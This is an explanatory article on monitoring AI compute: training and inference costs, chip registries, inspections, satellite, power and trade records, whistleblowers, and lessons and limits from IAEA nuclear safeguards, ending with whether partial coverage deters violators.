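By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter (a number the model adjusts as it learns) for each token, or piece of a word, in its training text. Running the finished model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Training takes far more computing than a single answer mainly because it involves far more text. Meta trained Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives the 3.8 × 10^25 operations in the table. A 1,000-token answer from the same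 model takes about 8 × 10^14 operations, or roughly two seconds of work for one chip in the example.

Barnett puts the size of the top open models at about one terabyte. A model this large needs several chips because its parameters do not fit into the memory of one, but it would just fit into a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. He estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

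A company that serves millions of customers still needs a huge number of chips, which keyholders could find, but somebody who wants to misuse a model needs far fewer. If keyholders control only training, their one chance to refuse a dangerous model comes before it exists. Once it has been trained, a thief or a buyer with one server could run a copy. The developer couldn't easily prove that it had destroyed the model either, because training leaves many copies on different chips. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

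Some dangerous uses may take more compute than a single server can supply. Developers can improve a model's results by letting it work on a problem for longer, and Barnett accepts that if a model is dangerous only when it runs for very long, dangerous use would require a large cluster. Keyholders could then cover those clusters without licensing every server.

Better training methods also reduce the compute a developer needs for a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest of those rates, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need 3.3 × 10^25 a year later, which the 10,000 hidden chips could perform in less than 100 days. At the fastest rate, about 500 chips could train it in the same time. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so limiting the size of each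 site may not limit the size of the run.

The range from 3 to 60 is too wide to show how long any threshold would remain useful. A government could keep lowering it, but each reduction would bring in smaller sites and more owners. Scher and Thiergart point out that better methods also help the companies with the most compute, so those companies may continue to have the most capable models. Watching the largest clusters might still be enough for a government that worries only about the most capable models of the day, but one that worries about a fixed ability, such as helping someone design a biological weapon, would eventually have to watch small clusters.

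### Finding chips and accounting for their use

Investigators can look for hidden buildings or follow chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart strongly prefer following chips, because fewer than twenty plants make the most advanced ones. Under a registry, every owner would record its chips and their location with a regulator, and a sale would not be complete until the buyer had updated the entry. This should work well for new chips but is much harder for the millions already sold, because a registry includes only the chips someone has entered.

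Once a regulator knows where chips are, it can ask what they have been used for. The 10,000 chips in the example provide 24 million chip-hours in 100 days. At their usual speed, a run of 10^25 operations would take about 7 million of those hours, so the owner would have to account for at least 17 million hours before an inspector could rule out such a run. A careful inspector would assume that the chips could work at their top speed, which would raise the requirement to about 21 million hours.

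The owner also has to prove that it used the computing hours as it claims. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which inspectors repeat small parts of a declared job in another data centre and compare the results. Both sides would have to trust that data centre with some of the owner's most valuable secrets, and no existing data centre is secure enough for rival governments. They also suggest limiting how much data can flow between small groups of chips, so that each group can answer customers' questions but cannot efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could check this limit with cameras and visits, without reading any code.

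Inspectors can start by checking a random sample of a data centre's chips against the registry, then use cameras to see whether anyone adds or removes chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also comparing the data centre with its declared design, as nuclear inspectors do with plants. This could reveal a hidden room with undeclared chips.

Satellite images and electricity records mainly help investigators find large sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and usually needs a row of cooling towers, which looks odd beside a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a shipping container. The figure of 10,000 comes from a single study of satellite images, in which software found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all the smaller ones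 in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but if an owner deliberately conceals a site, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think investigators can rule out even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Purchase and customs records can reveal chips that would not appear in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with large-scale smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to identify three routes by which restricted chips probably reach Chinese users. These methods show that chips have moved, but they often don't show which building the chips are in.

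Whistleblowers can report things that leave no trace for outsiders to find, such as a false entry in a registry, but they may report them late. The NSA's secret surveillance programme ran for four years before a newspaper revealed it. The training run in the example takes 100 days, so it could finish before anyone reports it.

The table sets out how Scher and Thiergart rate these methods and what Barnett concludes about them.

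| Method | Scher and Thiergart: feasibility and time needed | Barnett |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | High, under a year | Governments should find existing stockpiles now, since tracking new chips is considerably easier |
| Accounting for chip-hours by repeating part of the work | Medium, one to five years | Monitoring must advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states |
| Inspections that count chips | High, under a year, if governments grant access | States may refuse access to military sites, although nuclear rivals have accepted intrusive inspections |
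| Purchase and financial records | High, under a year | Supply records and analysis of power infrastructure could partly replace visits to sensitive sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | High, under a year | Legal protection for employees should be part of any minimum transparency rules |

The ratings are rough estimates of whether people could put a method to work, not of how often it would catch a violation. The two columns are also not independent, because all three researchers worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that favours international limits on AI development. Still, the researchers are fairly pessimistic about their own proposals. Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they survey need years of research, and that access for inspectors can often make up for missing technology. Nearly all the methods rated ready within a year depend on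 that access, which is a political problem.

### The nuclear comparison

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has faced the problem of undeclared sites for decades. Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the agency check that they do not divert nuclear material to bombs. For the first twenty years of this system, the agency concentrated on material and plants that governments had declared.

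Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. They discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, part of it at Tuwaitha, near buildings they had been inspecting. A defector's information helped, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a military base. The earlier inspections had been accurate about the material Iraq declared but had missed the secret programme.

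In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement meant to uncover undeclared nuclear work. A country that accepts it must report much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of certain enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary. Iran stopped applying it in 2021, when inspectors most wanted the access it gave them.

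The standard safeguards agreement also contains a deliberate gap. The treaty bans nuclear weapons but not nuclear-powered submarines, so paragraph 14 lets a country withdraw material from inspection for a military use such as naval fuel. The country must promise not to use the material in weapons and tell the agency how much it has withdrawn. It does not have to reveal military secrets, and inspections resume when the material returns to civilian use. For decades, no country used the clause. Australia and Brazil, which plan to have nuclear-powered submarines, have since opened talks with the agency about special arrangements.

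This clause resembles a defence exemption in an AI law, but the inspectors at least learn how much material is outside their control. The European AI Act requires no such figure for exempt military computing. The clause is therefore a precedent for making governments report how much computing they have exempted.

The comparison with nuclear material also fails in other ways. Nuclear material is radioactive, and handling it leaves particles that inspectors may find years later. Scher and Thiergart note that a lost AI chip looks much like any other computer and has no comparable signature. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount changes slowly as engineering improves. But the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall by two-thirds or more in a year.

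A country can also give up nuclear material in a way that inspectors can check. South Africa dismantled its bombs around 1990, and the IAEA later compared the country's uranium with its production records. But a trained model is a file that can be copied, so surrendering one copy does little to prove that no others exist.

Chips are easier to control than nuclear material in two respects. Very few companies can make advanced chips, whereas many countries can mine uranium. Chips also become outdated within several years, while plutonium lasts for millennia. A hidden AI programme that could not get new chips would therefore fall further behind the leading developers, although better methods might still allow it to reach a given level of danger.

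### Whether partial coverage still deters

Some researchers think a scheme with large gaps could be nearly useless. Barnett argues that even if governments can track most chips, the rest may be enough for a large unmonitored training run. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if investigators cannot find hidden sites, they monitor only the compute that owners choose to show, as the IAEA did in Iraq. Gaps also give honest developers a reason to move their work to a country outside the scheme.

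Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about imperfect measures, especially in combination. If four independent methods each have a 30 per cent chance of finding a site, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76 per cent. This figure depends on the methods being independent, but a government that can hide a building from satellites can probably also falsify its electricity records.

Partial coverage also slows people down. A run of 10^26 operations takes 29 days on 100,000 chips, 289 days on 10,000 and almost eight years on 1,000. Scher and Thiergart would like safeguards to make a forbidden run take more than a hundred times as long. If a violator would otherwise have used 100,000 chips, the scheme would have to limit them to fewer than 1,000, too few for satellite images and power records to be of much help. It would have to rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory.

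How much coverage a scheme needs depends on its purpose. If one unapproved model could cause a catastrophe, which is the danger Barnett has in mind, a scheme that covers 95 per cent of compute may still fail. If the aim is to make leading companies test their models before release, 95 per cent would be very good. Companies also have more to lose than governments, because they need customers, investors and a supply of new chips, and their employees can talk to the press. Partial coverage would probably deter most companies but not a determined state with billions of dollars to spend.

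Deterrence also requires someone to act on what investigators find. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples, but the country left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Keyholders would have even less power over an undeclared cluster than the IAEA had over North Korea, because they cannot withhold a signature from an owner who never asks for one. Prosecutors, customs officers or other governments would have to stop the owner.
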